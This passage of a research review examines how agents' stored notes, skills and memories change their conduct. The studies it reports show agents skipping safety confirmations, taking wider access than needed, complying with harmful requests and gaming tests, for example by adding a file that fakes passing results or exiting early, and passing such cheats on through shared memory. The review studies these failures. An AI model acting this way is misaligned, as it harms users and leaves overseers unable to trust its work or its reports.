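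The administrator note is different because it concerns one company's server, which the model learned nothing about in training. An observation, such as the list of the account's permissions, could outweigh the note. But coding agents often give observations too little weight. In Xu and Wu's experiment, they usually followed the instruction file over the code in front of them until Xu and Wu added one sentence telling them not to. How an agent weighs a note against what it sees seems to depend heavily on the harness's instructions about the note's authority.

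### When a stored record resembles the task

Agents follow a stored record more closely when it resembles the current task, whether or not the record is correct. Zidi Xiong, Yuping Lin and colleagues studied this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (ACL 2026), using three agents that mostly ran on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, one plans the path of a self-driving car, and one identifies attacks on a computer network. Each agent retrieves one to four similar past tasks and what it did on them. All three showed experience-following, meaning that their outputs were closer to the stored ones when the tasks were more alike.

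Part of this pattern would appear even without copying, since similar tasks tend to have similar correct answers. Better evidence comes from varying which records the agents could store. All versions of the agents started with the same correct or nearly correct records. One never added to them, one stored every attempt, one stored the attempts that a language model approved, and one stored only attempts that matched the known answer closely enough.

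| Agent | No new records (%) | All attempts stored (%) | Model-approved attempts stored (%) | Verified attempts stored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 16.9 | 13.0 | 31.4 | 38.9 |
| Driving | 40.5 | 32.5 | 37.0 | 50.9 |
| Network attacks | 60.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 63.3 |

Storing every attempt made two of the agents worse than if they had learned nothing new. To confirm that errors were spreading through the records, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved tasks but replaced each stored output with the correct one. The agent immediately did better. The gap between the two versions kept growing when the agent stored every attempt, or every attempt that a model approved, but closed when it stored only verified attempts.

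Under the odds rule, a close resemblance raises a record's likelihood ratio, but an error in the record does not lower it, because the agent can't see the error. The agent then stores its own copy of the mistake, which looks like new evidence in the next task.

Some stored records closely resembled the task but helped little because the agent's output did not follow them. Deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results raised the patient-records agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% when a reliable check measured those results. When a language model did the checking, the same policy lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

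These results suggest that the server agent's habit is narrow. A stored record of asking for rights would influence another package installation most and have very little effect on sorting a calendar. That would help the habit pass the content test but make the breadth test harder to pass, unless a rewrite turned the record into a general rule.

### Training a system to use its memory

Developers can also train the parts of a system that decide what memory the model sees. In *MemSkill*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose how an agent writes its memories. The network picks from a set of routines, such as one for recording where objects are, and a language model with fixed weights applies the ones it picks. Reinforcement learning rewards the network when the resulting memories lead to correct answers or completed tasks. Another fixed model regularly reviews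 failures and revises the routines.

On ALFWorld, the trained system raised the success rate of Llama-3.3-70B from 68.0% without memory to 80.4%. Qwen3-Next-80B, which used the same routines without further training, rose from 62.0% to 81.3%. The best untrained memory systems achieved much of this gain, reaching 77.8% for Llama and 74.0% for Qwen. The benefit of learning to choose routines was clearer on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, where picking them at random lowered the score from 53.8 to 48.4 for Llama and from 54.1 to 42.8 for Qwen.

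The gains in these experiments came from giving an unchanged language model more useful text, so they do not show that a model learned to rely more on its memory. Other methods train the model. Jeripity Venkata describes Knowledgeable-R1, a 2025 system that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to rely on its own knowledge and when to rely on the supplied text. *Experience Makes Skillful* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) names two systems, SkillRL and Skill-SD, that update a model's weights while building a library of skills. Such training could change the likelihood ratio that a model in effect assigns to every lesson it reads.

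Sun and colleagues chose to leave the weights alone. Their medical agent, SkeMex, learns how useful each skill has been and retrieves skills by this score:

score = λ₁ · similarity + λ₂ · usefulness + λ₃ · recency

The λs set how much each part counts, and recency fades if an agent stops using a skill. A skill's usefulness rises when the agent uses it well and does better than its average on that kind of case, and falls when the agent follows the skill to a bad result. The comparison with the average keeps a skill from earning credit just because it came up in easy cases. The system reportedly does better than other memory-based agents on a range of clinical tasks.

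Scoring skills this way estimates from outcomes how much weight each one deserves. Like the automatic checks on database queries, it would probably leave the administrator note in place, because unneeded access requests do not lower the success rate. The note's recency would also stay high because the agent keeps using it. Feedback based on task success would count against the note only if developers also penalized unnecessary access.

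## Which prevails when a lesson conflicts with trained values?

Trained values usually prevail when training has strongly discouraged the conduct a lesson encourages and the model recognizes the conflict. But many lessons don't openly conflict with trained values. In the most direct experiments, a note recording a user's harmless request led models to skip precautions that they almost always took without the note.

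### How training sets the starting odds

Once a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by rewarding some responses more than others. A common method also penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, the version that existed before this stage. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the policy that this method would reach if it worked perfectly, which in slightly shortened form is

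π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π_base(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x, r is the reward for that response, and Z(x) rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β means a weaker penalty, so training pushes harder. In a comparison of two responses, Z(x) cancels out:

trained odds = base odds × exp(β·Δ)

Δ is the difference in reward between the two. Because Δ is in an exponent, a small difference in reward can produce a large difference in behavior. With β = 10, a Δ of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a Δ of 0.7 multiplies them by about 1,100. With β = 20, the same differences multiply the odds by 7.4 and 1.2 million.

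Suppose the base model would ask for administrator rights at odds of 1:9, and training with β = 10 rewards holding back 0.7 more than asking. The odds of asking fall to about 1:9,900, close to the 1:9,999 used for a trained aversion in the odds example. The table shows how independent lessons, each with a likelihood ratio of 6, would then change the odds.

| Independent lessons | Chance of asking from 1:9 | Chance of asking from 1:9,999 |
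|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 96% | 2% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 44% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 82% |

After three lessons, an agent without the training almost always asks, while an agent with it rarely does. Enough lessons would still overcome the training, because both multiply the odds of asking. Passing even odds would take about six lessons if each counted equally, or about eleven if each further lesson counted for less, as in the experiments of Bigelow and colleagues.

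In one experiment, a weakly trained preference gave way to accumulated experience. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool on mathematics problems. Over five rounds, they added more easy problems to the models' context, which the models could usually solve without the tool. On hard problems, tool use fell from 59% to 29% in one copy and from 57% to 17% in the other. It fell from 45% to 25% in the original model, so after five rounds the extra training had little or no visible effect. Developers reinforce values such as honesty far more heavily and over a much wider range of situations, so it should take more experience to wear them down.

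The table also assumes that a lesson affects the model equally strongly before and after training. That may be wrong, because the reward gap can depend on the prompt x, which includes everything in the context. If training rewarded the model for respecting users' recorded preferences, a note saying that the user prefers full access would shrink the gap that normally discourages asking.

### Written rules against security and privacy

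*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tests how long a model follows rules that oppose its trained values. The agent worked through 12 programming tasks in a row with such rules in an AGENTS.md file. One rule favored efficiency over security and had the agent rely on an earlier login check when handling payments. Another favored convenience over security and had the agent write test passwords into the code. The third favored usefulness over privacy and had the agent pass on user records without anonymizing them. The researchers also wrote the opposite rule for each pair of values.

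Every version ran with and without pressure, in the form of code comments arguing against the rule. These ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice about legal penalties. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each did ten runs per version. A program searched the code for violations, and another model judged whether they were deliberate.

GPT-5 mini stopped following the efficiency rule under pressure from comments about security. Its violations rose from none at the start to 100% by the ninth task, and the judge considered them deliberate. When comments favored privacy, it went from never violating the usefulness rule to violating it nearly every time. Haiku 4.5 also stopped following the usefulness rule under pressure, and both models increasingly left the passwords out of the code. When the rule favored security or privacy and the comments argued the other way, the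 two models hardly changed their behavior.

Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 were exceptions. Both almost always followed the efficiency rule, although Grok broke it on every task in one of its ten runs. Grok also drifted away from privacy. When a rule required anonymized records and there were complaints about lost data in the comments, it sent full records in some runs and told the user so. Saebo and colleagues suggest that Grok's safety training may have been weaker.

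The agents mostly followed the rules when no comments argued against them, even though the rules opposed security or privacy. Without that pressure, GPT-5 mini and Grok did increasingly leave out the passwords, but the judge did not find these omissions deliberate. So a trained value rarely overrode a written rule until something in the project gave the model a reason to act on that value. An agent with a stored lesson to skip a slow security check might follow it as long as nothing in its tasks brings up the risk.

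The comments may have been more persuasive in one direction, since it is harder to argue forcefully for speed than for avoiding a legal penalty. The projects were also small, and each choice had only two outcomes. The rules were much stronger than most lessons because they stayed in the instructions throughout, under headings such as "mandatory", and most came with an example for each of the 12 tasks. A trained value should override a single retrieved sentence more easily than it overrides these rules, although a library can hold many such sentences.

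### Goals under pressure and copied records

The experiment built on an earlier one about goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated investment fund for 30 rounds, with instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions. News articles and emails pushed for the other goal. The drift score was the share of the budget invested according to the goal without pressure minus the share with pressure, so a drop from 80% to 60% would score 0.2.

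Across four models from 2024, drift scores ran from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions, so the models drifted further toward protecting the environment than away from it. Arike and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from the models' preferences or from differences between the messages. While designing the test, they noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which are aims of the models' training. Telling the model that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift.

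Newer models resist such pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the profit test in *Inherited Goal Drift*, and every model except GPT-4o-mini showed practically no drift over 30 rounds. They also built a hospital simulation in which the agent was instructed to treat insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models still followed the instruction. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This counts against the idea that trained values reliably override a written instruction, although the models may have treated the simulated deaths as unreal.

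Records of past conduct swayed some models that arguments had not swayed. Menon and colleagues had the newer models continue for ten rounds from a 30-round record in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its profit goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but pursued it badly, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 returned to it consistently. In a harder version, the record covered 32 rounds of a temporary goal and ten rounds after it had ended, and only GPT-5.1 recovered fully. The drift carried over much less in the hospital simulation, so the effect depends on the setting.

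Arike and colleagues had already found signs that agents copy the pattern of earlier actions. Drift grew with the length of the record when they replaced those actions with random text, but mostly did not when they padded the context with one repeated word. They call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. It fits the finding that stored trajectories often influence agents more than lessons do. A library of records in which the agent sought wide access could therefore erode its caution even if no lesson recommended doing so. But Menon's models saw one continuous record, which is a stronger influence than a few retrieved excerpts.

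### Instructions that lose their effect

Training can also keep a text from steering a model by making the model worse at understanding what the text asks for. Dierking and colleagues tested this with questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable options that represented opposite ends of a cultural scale, such as putting the individual or the group first. They used six scales and three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4), and trained 12 copies of each model, one toward each end of each scale.

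Early in training, the copies began choosing the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt was neutral. With more training, explicit instructions to answer from the opposing side also stopped working, even on topics left out of training. The researchers then asked the models which option matched the opposing view, to test whether they were unable to follow the instruction or refusing to. On most questions where the instruction failed, the models couldn't identify the matching option either, and only a smaller set of failures looked like refusal.

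Further training on identifying the options, with no practice in following instructions, brought Llama-3.1 from near zero to over 90% on both abilities, and it mostly kept its trained default. Part of the recovery may have come from the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt. The training was also deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues don't present it as a picture of deployed models. Some copies that failed the multiple-choice test could still argue for the opposing view in their own words, although further training weakened this too.

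If the same thing happens in deployed models, it would mainly weaken lessons that describe an outlook, such as "favor independence over supervision", because the model has to work out what conduct they imply. The administrator note specifies the action, so a model could easily recognize it. The effect would also weaken good lessons whenever training had pushed the model the other way.

A text can also work at first and then lose its effect. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) ran ten-turn conversations between an assistant and a second model playing the user. The assistants, two Llama models and Qwen3-14B, already leaned toward concern for everyone's welfare over personal power, and toward independence over security. The researchers steered the assistant toward one value and had the simulated user argue for the same value or its opposite. In 39 of the 48 combinations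 where the steering and the user favored opposite values, the value the model already favored prevailed on average over the conversation.

Half of these combinations altered the model's internal activations, which no stored text can do directly. Prompts left the conversation fluent, but their effect often faded or reversed. With an instruction to favor power and a user pushing the same way, Llama-3.1-8B moved toward power for three or four turns, but by the seventh it was back to favoring everyone's welfare. Reminders triggered by signs of drift prevented this reversal, but they did no better than the plain instruction on the other pair of values.

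Liscio and colleagues measured values with a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, and didn't check its scores against human judgments. Their results therefore describe the model's internal representations, and its actions could differ. If the fading also occurs in agents, a harness that reloads its lessons at the start of every session would keep restoring their effect. The administrator note applies in the first few steps, before any fading.

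### An agent's own notes against trained caution

Researchers supplied the instructions in these experiments. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested notes that agents had written themselves. An agent started a small coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the chore and saved a note. Liang and colleagues then loaded the note into a new session with a high-stakes task, such as a large payment, in which asking the user or running an available check would have revealed a problem.

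Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped this precaution in under 1% of runs. With the notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the kind of task, and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. So the notes usually overrode Sonnet 4.6's trained caution, and overrode Opus 4.7's in about half of runs. In the worst case, the notes multiplied the odds of an unsafe action by more than 400, compared with 6 in the server example. The notes came only from coding chores but had about the same effect on everyday tasks.

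A likely reason is that the notes recorded what the user wanted, and respecting users' wishes is itself a trained value. Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". The model then had to choose between deferring to the user and protecting the user from a mistake. The same pattern appears in the goal-drift tests, where the comments and emails that swayed models often appealed to security, privacy or helpfulness.

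The notes also left out the circumstances. Liang and colleagues rated 93% of 599 notes as giving broader permission than the user had. The raw transcript of the chore, which shows how little was at stake, raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60%, usually less than the notes did. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because many of their lessons were vague, while a note such as "just proceed" tells the agent what to do in every task. When the task was to apply a batch of already reviewed decisions, transcripts affected three of the five models tested about as much as notes did.

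Resistance varied with the model and the behavior. In another experiment, agents wrote notes while correctly updating outdated software tests. They then faced programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so they could pass only by cheating. The notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% of tasks, while Claude Fable 5's barely changed. Other notes did affect Fable 5, however. When given notes about a user who had been hurt by uncritical feedback, it claimed to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without the notes.

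These experiments favored the notes because the harness loaded them automatically and because the notes recorded a preference a user had actually expressed. The administrator note records only the agent's own conclusion from a stalled task, so a model might give it less authority.

### Skills and harmful requests

A skill can weaken trained restraint even if it contains no advice to misbehave. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave five mostly small models harmful requests, with and without skills drawn from harmless work. Without skills, the models took at least one unsafe action in 43% of runs on average. With relevant skills, they did so in 53%. With randomly chosen skills the rate was still 43%, so the increase came from the skills' relevance to the task. In one case, an agent refused to put a phone in a microwave, but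 when given a general skill for operating appliances, it put the phone in despite noting the danger.

The researchers also compared runs of the same requests one by one, and the totals match those of Qwen3-30B. Of the 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, so the model's restraint held in about two-thirds. Of the 165 that were unsafe without skills, 11 became safe. Improving the skills on harmless tasks alone raised success on those tasks by 9.6 points, but it also raised unsafe actions by 4.9 points.

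A skill of this kind makes the harmful task easier to carry out but contains no argument against the model's values. The user supplies the harmful purpose. A program that checked each action before it took effect lowered the rate of unsafe actions by 24 to 46 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, while the agents kept some of their gains on harmless tasks.

Models rarely object to openly harmful skills either. *SkillHarm* (2026) reports that the agents it tested rarely refused explicitly. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) found that malicious skills consistently increased unsafe conduct, and that models sometimes acted unsafely on the same tasks without any skill. In both benchmarks someone else supplied the skills, and an agent has even less reason to suspect its own notes.

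### Conduct that training barely covers

A trained value can restrain a lesson only if it applies to the conduct the lesson recommends. Asking for administrator rights to install software is routine, so a model that would never help with fraud may still do it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take more access than they need. Each of its 544 scenarios offered six tools that could all do the job, three with narrow access and three with wide access. The researchers also made the narrow tools fail temporarily, for reasons such as a connection error.

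Six of the eleven models used a wide-access tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B did so in 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures of narrow tools had a large effect. GPT-5.2 started with a wide-access tool in only five scenarios, but it switched to a wide-access tool in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. The administrator note also began with a stalled task, so an agent may seek more access in the same situations that produce such lessons. *FORTIS* (2026) found that models across families also tend to take more access than necessary when choosing among skills under ordinary conditions.

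A stored note might still raise a model's rate of unnecessary access, even if that rate is low without memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had some of the lowest rates, between 0% and 7% depending on the field, but its notes raised the rate of unsafe actions from under 1% to as much as 81%. Neither study tested whether a stored note would increase its unnecessary access, which would be the direct test of the administrator note.

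Yang, Bu and their colleagues found that general safety training did not reliably make models choose the narrower tool. Training aimed specifically at this choice greatly reduced unnecessary access and largely preserved the models' other abilities. The skeptical argument depends on models being very unlikely to seek such access. Developers can train models to be that way, but they can't assume that ordinary safety training has already done it.

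Training can also instil a bad tendency, because the reweighting formula amplifies whatever the reward favors. If agents with wide access finish more tasks, and training rewards finished tasks, asking for access could earn the higher reward. With the numbers from the server example reversed, a gap of 0.7 in favor of asking would raise the odds of asking from 1:9 to about 122:1, a 99% chance even without a lesson. Opus 4.8 cheated on 29% of tasks without memory, which may similarly be because training rewarded passing tests. When training favors asking for access, a lesson to seek it would not conflict with the trained tendency.

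## What evidence shows that stored lessons do shift conduct?

Several experiments show that stored experience can substantially change an agent's conduct, even when all of that experience comes from harmless work. In most of them, the content of the memory causes the change. Few researchers have tested whether the change carries over to different kinds of tasks, and simple instructions often weaken it.

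### Harmless work and harmful requests

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B fix ordinary software bugs for three rounds and distil strategies from its trajectories. They then asked it for harmful code, with and without the strategies in its context. Adding the strategies lowered the share of requests it refused from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share it carried out from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, it apparently neither refused nor delivered what was requested.

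This drop is far too large to be due to chance, but the researchers didn't compare the strategies with other text of the same length. The group that ran the damaged-lesson experiments later made that comparison for a similar effect. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models experience from harmless tasks only, on websites or in a simulated household. In one version, the agents used a fixed library of workflows, and in another they kept adding lessons as they worked. In both, the harness retrieved three items at each step.

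The researchers then tested the agents on harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of these requests that the agents carried out before and after they received the fixed library.

| Model | Browser tasks (100) | Website cases (657) | Household tasks (269) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
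| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Some of these increases are small, and Claude's six-point gain on 100 browser tasks could be due to chance. But all 21 comparisons went in the same direction, which would almost never happen by chance.

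Zhao and colleagues argue that the cause is a bias toward carrying out tasks. Agents store what they did to complete their work, so the library has many ways to proceed and almost nothing on when to stop. For a household request to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on, the retrieved lessons were to focus on the objects the task needs, to locate an object before using it, and not to worry much about extra steps. These are all advice for doing the task, though none recommends damaging anything.

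Annotators sorted the cases in which an agent had acted safely without lessons and unsafely with them. Most of these changes came from a step that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something, or from a generic routine, such as opening a container and placing an object in it. In the rest, the lessons had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, and the agent had counted as safe before only because a formatting error kept it from finishing. These cases made up 39% of Claude's changes on household tasks and 18% to 33% of the other models', so part of the increase in unsafe behavior on those tasks reflects better formatting rather than weaker restraint.

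### Specific advice or examples of compliance?

To rule out an effect of length, the researchers removed the retrieved lessons and had GPT-4o expand the agent's standing instructions by the same amount. GPT-4o agents carried out 51% of the harmful browser tasks with the growing library of lessons, compared with 37% without lessons and 38% with the longer instructions. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 64%, 48% and 49%. The longer context therefore did not cause the increase. The control slightly favors this conclusion, because the expansion could include extra constraints that may have made the agents more careful. On household tasks, the expansion lowered Claude's rate from 30.1% to 26.8%.

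A second experiment comes closer to swapping a lesson for its opposite. Zhao's team added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the harmless experience and varied whether the agent had carried out those tasks or refused them. When the added records showed the agent carrying out the tasks, GPT-4o complied with more and more harmful requests. When they showed it refusing, the increase was much smaller, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. The experiment also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models.

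These results pass the content test in a broad sense, since the library's overall message changed conduct. They don't show that any particular lesson was responsible, and the odds rule suggests that none had to be. GPT-4o's rise from 37% to 50% multiplies its odds of compliance by about 1.7. If the three retrieved items contributed equally, each would need a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, compared with 6 for the administrator note in the earlier example. The library could therefore have a visible effect even if each item were nearly neutral. Consistent with this, agents became less safe as the harness retrieved more items. On household tasks, agents that received seven or nine items did worse than those that received one or three.

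How well examples of compliance work depends on what they are about. In the experiments on harmful requests and skills described in the previous section, randomly chosen skills had no effect, while relevant ones raised the rate of unsafe actions.

In the same group's earlier analysis, lessons had little influence near the end of a task. In the safety experiments, retrieved lessons had a strong influence, by a related measure, through the later layers of three Qwen3 models. This is probably because the contexts contained only the instructions, the lessons and the new request, with no long record of the current task. A lesson may therefore matter most at the start of a task, when the agent decides whether to do it.

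### Records of rewarded actions

In another experiment, Shao's team wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of an agent's actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. Without the history, none of the seven models acted unsafely. With it, models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose, in more than 60% of cases, an action that had earned good feedback before but was bad for the user or the company. In one case, a medical agent told someone who had been shot to take deep breaths. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of unsafe actions and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest.

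The rate was zero without memory, so the stored histories were clearly the cause. But the researchers wrote those histories to make the rewarded action the wrong one, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent's own history would be this misleading.

They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B, giving it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. This sudden change fits the formula from Bigelow's experiments, in which conduct barely moves while evidence accumulates and then shifts quickly. But the explanation comes from reading the logs. They could have tested it directly by deleting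 the refund record and rerunning the later rounds.

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied misleading memory on a larger scale in *MemEvoBench*. Their benchmark has 108 cases in which a user asks for advice on subjects such as health, finance and privacy, and 83 in which an agent carries out a workflow with tools. Each case includes a library of sound and misleading entries. The misleading ones, such as a story about coffee curing a headache, are mostly accurate but leave out a warning or generalize too far. The agent handles three related requests in a row, and the harness adds each of its responses to the library.

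In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers. Averaged over nine models and both kinds of case, the unsafe rate was 76% in the first round and 80% in the next two without this feedback. With it, the rate went from 75% to 85% to 88%. (These averages come from the results for each model. The paper's own summary gives lower figures for two of the rounds.)

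To find out how much of this came from memory, Xie's team gave some of the models the same requests with no library. The table shows unsafe rates in the three rounds, without the biased feedback.

| Kind of case | Model | With memory (%) | Without memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Qwen3-32B | 85.2, 91.7, 89.8 | 50.5, 71.7, 66.7 |
| Advice | Qwen3-Next-80B | 84.2, 80.5, 79.6 | 42.6, 61.1, 64.8 |
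| Advice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.0, 55.0, 55.0 | 27.3, 32.3, 21.2 |
| Workflow | Qwen3-32B | 77.1, 86.9, 89.2 | 78.3, 83.1, 89.2 |
| Workflow | Qwen3-Next-80B | 78.3, 80.7, 84.3 | 77.1, 84.3, 88.0 |

Removing the memory lowered the unsafe rate by 15 to 42 points when the models gave advice, so misleading entries did steer them. It made almost no difference in the workflow cases, where agents shared private information and made similar mistakes whether or not they had a history of doing so. The unsafe rate in these cases also rose from round to round without any memory, which suggests that the later requests were harder. The rise is therefore weak evidence that memory gets worse as it accumulates.

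When the researchers stored the same workflow entries in A-MEM, a system that organizes and links memories, both Qwen models did 12 to 20 points better than with no memory. A library that contains bad entries can evidently make an agent safer overall if the agent uses the good ones well.

### Useful lessons that apply too widely

A lesson that helps with some tasks can also hurt performance on others. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a free-form lesson after each task, then measured its effect on different groups of tasks, including tasks the lesson should help with, similar-looking tasks that don't call for it, and tasks the agent could already do. Many lessons raised scores on the first group and lowered them on the second. The broadest lessons did the most harm. Some of the harmful lessons contained a valid rule, and the researchers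 could often repair them by narrowing the conditions for using it.

They then built a gate that tests each lesson before storing it. The agent tries the lesson temporarily, and the system keeps it only if

G ≥ 0.03, P ≤ 0.05 and D ≤ 0.01

G is the average gain on tasks that the lesson should help with. P is the share of boundary cases, including the lookalikes, in which the score falls or the lesson doesn't have its expected effect. D is the average loss on tasks that the agent could already do. If a lesson helps but causes failures in a clearly separate set of situations, the system narrows the lesson's conditions once and retests it.

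In one run, the gate kept 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected 101 others that had helped enough to pass the first condition, and that a system judging lessons only by whether they helped would have stored. The rejected 101 failed in 22.8% of the boundary cases, compared with 1.3% for the lessons the gate kept. Removing the boundary cases from the gate raised the share of stored lessons that did harm from 3.6% to 10.6%, but lowered success on WebArena only from 39.8% to 37.4%.

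Tang's team describes some of the rejected lessons as unsafe shortcuts, but the tests measure task scores, not harm to users. Like the outcome checks described earlier, the gate would probably keep the administrator note. If the checker also counted unnecessary requests as failures, and the agent made three in 16 boundary cases, P would be 19% and the note could not pass as written.

Gates of this kind can also be wrong about a lesson. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut the share of harmful updates that an agent accepted from 12.4% to 6.2%, but also made it reject 16.5% of the useful ones. The verdict at the time of the update matched the results on later, unseen tasks only about 56% of the time.

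### Shortcuts that carry over to new tasks

The accumulation claim is mainly about instrumental strategies. Researchers have come closest to testing it by studying shortcuts, which get a good result without doing the work properly, and unsafe procedures saved as skills.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carried only a skill library from one task to the next. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends local configuration files, which can contain passwords, to an outside address, and to save this as the standard procedure. Many tasks later, the agent gets a request for only the standard scripts. It finds the skill and sends the files out again. Without the skill, it handles the same request safely.

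In one study, researchers built 25 sequences of 21 tasks, in which groups of malicious tasks alternated with related harmless ones. The last three tasks in each sequence were harmless and ran in a new session. The researchers tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for writing skills. All 21 produced unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 then caused harm. The harm rate averaged 13.1% and reached 30.7% in the worst combination. It stayed near zero for agents whose skill library never changed. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average fell to 1.5%.

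This is good evidence that the content of particular skills changed the agent's behavior. Examples that showed only compliance, taken from harmless tasks, had little effect. However, malicious users had asked for the unsafe steps, so the experiment doesn't show an agent arriving at a bad strategy by itself.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested whether cheating can pass from one agent to another through shared memory. They first trained two small models on documents about ways to cheat an automatic test and rewarded them for passing such tests. One learned to add a file that makes failed tests appear to pass, and the other learned to end the program before a test could fail. In each of 12 rounds, a cheating agent and a normal one separately solved the same new programming problem. The harness stored both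 solutions with their test results, and the normal agent could read them in later rounds.

The researchers counted a solution as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary test and failed a stricter one. The table shows the percentage of the normal agents' solutions that counted as cheats. In the last column, the cheating agent was a copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro that had picked up the early-exit trick from other agents' code.

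| Normal agent | Learned from the added-file cheat (%) | Learned from the early-exit cheat (%) | Learned from Gemini's version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 16.0 | 19.7 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.7 | 13.0 | 38.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.1 | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 0.3 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The other eight models never exceeded 7.3%. The weakest ones may have been unable to use the tricks, but GPT-5.5 certainly could have.

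The form of the cheat also mattered. The added file looks like a normal part of the tests, while a bare command to end the program looks out of place. Gemini's version hid the command inside normal code, often with comments justifying it. In a related test without a growing memory, the researchers showed normal agents solutions from half-trained versions of the small models, which rarely cheated. Almost none of the agents then cheated, so the tricks in the code caused the cheating, not the mere presence of a teammate's work.

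The memory contained code and test results, not lessons, and nothing in it explicitly recommended cheating. The experiment therefore belongs with the evidence that agents copy records that resemble the current task. Because all the problems were of one kind, it also can't show whether an agent that learned to cheat on programming tests would cut corners on other kinds of tasks.

The same limit applies to *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), in which models played ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games. The solution was available to any model that looked for it. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to discover this, but a model that had cheated once almost always did so again. This may be partly because the model then knew where the solution was. The experiment had no version in which the model kept this knowledge but lost the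 record of having used it.

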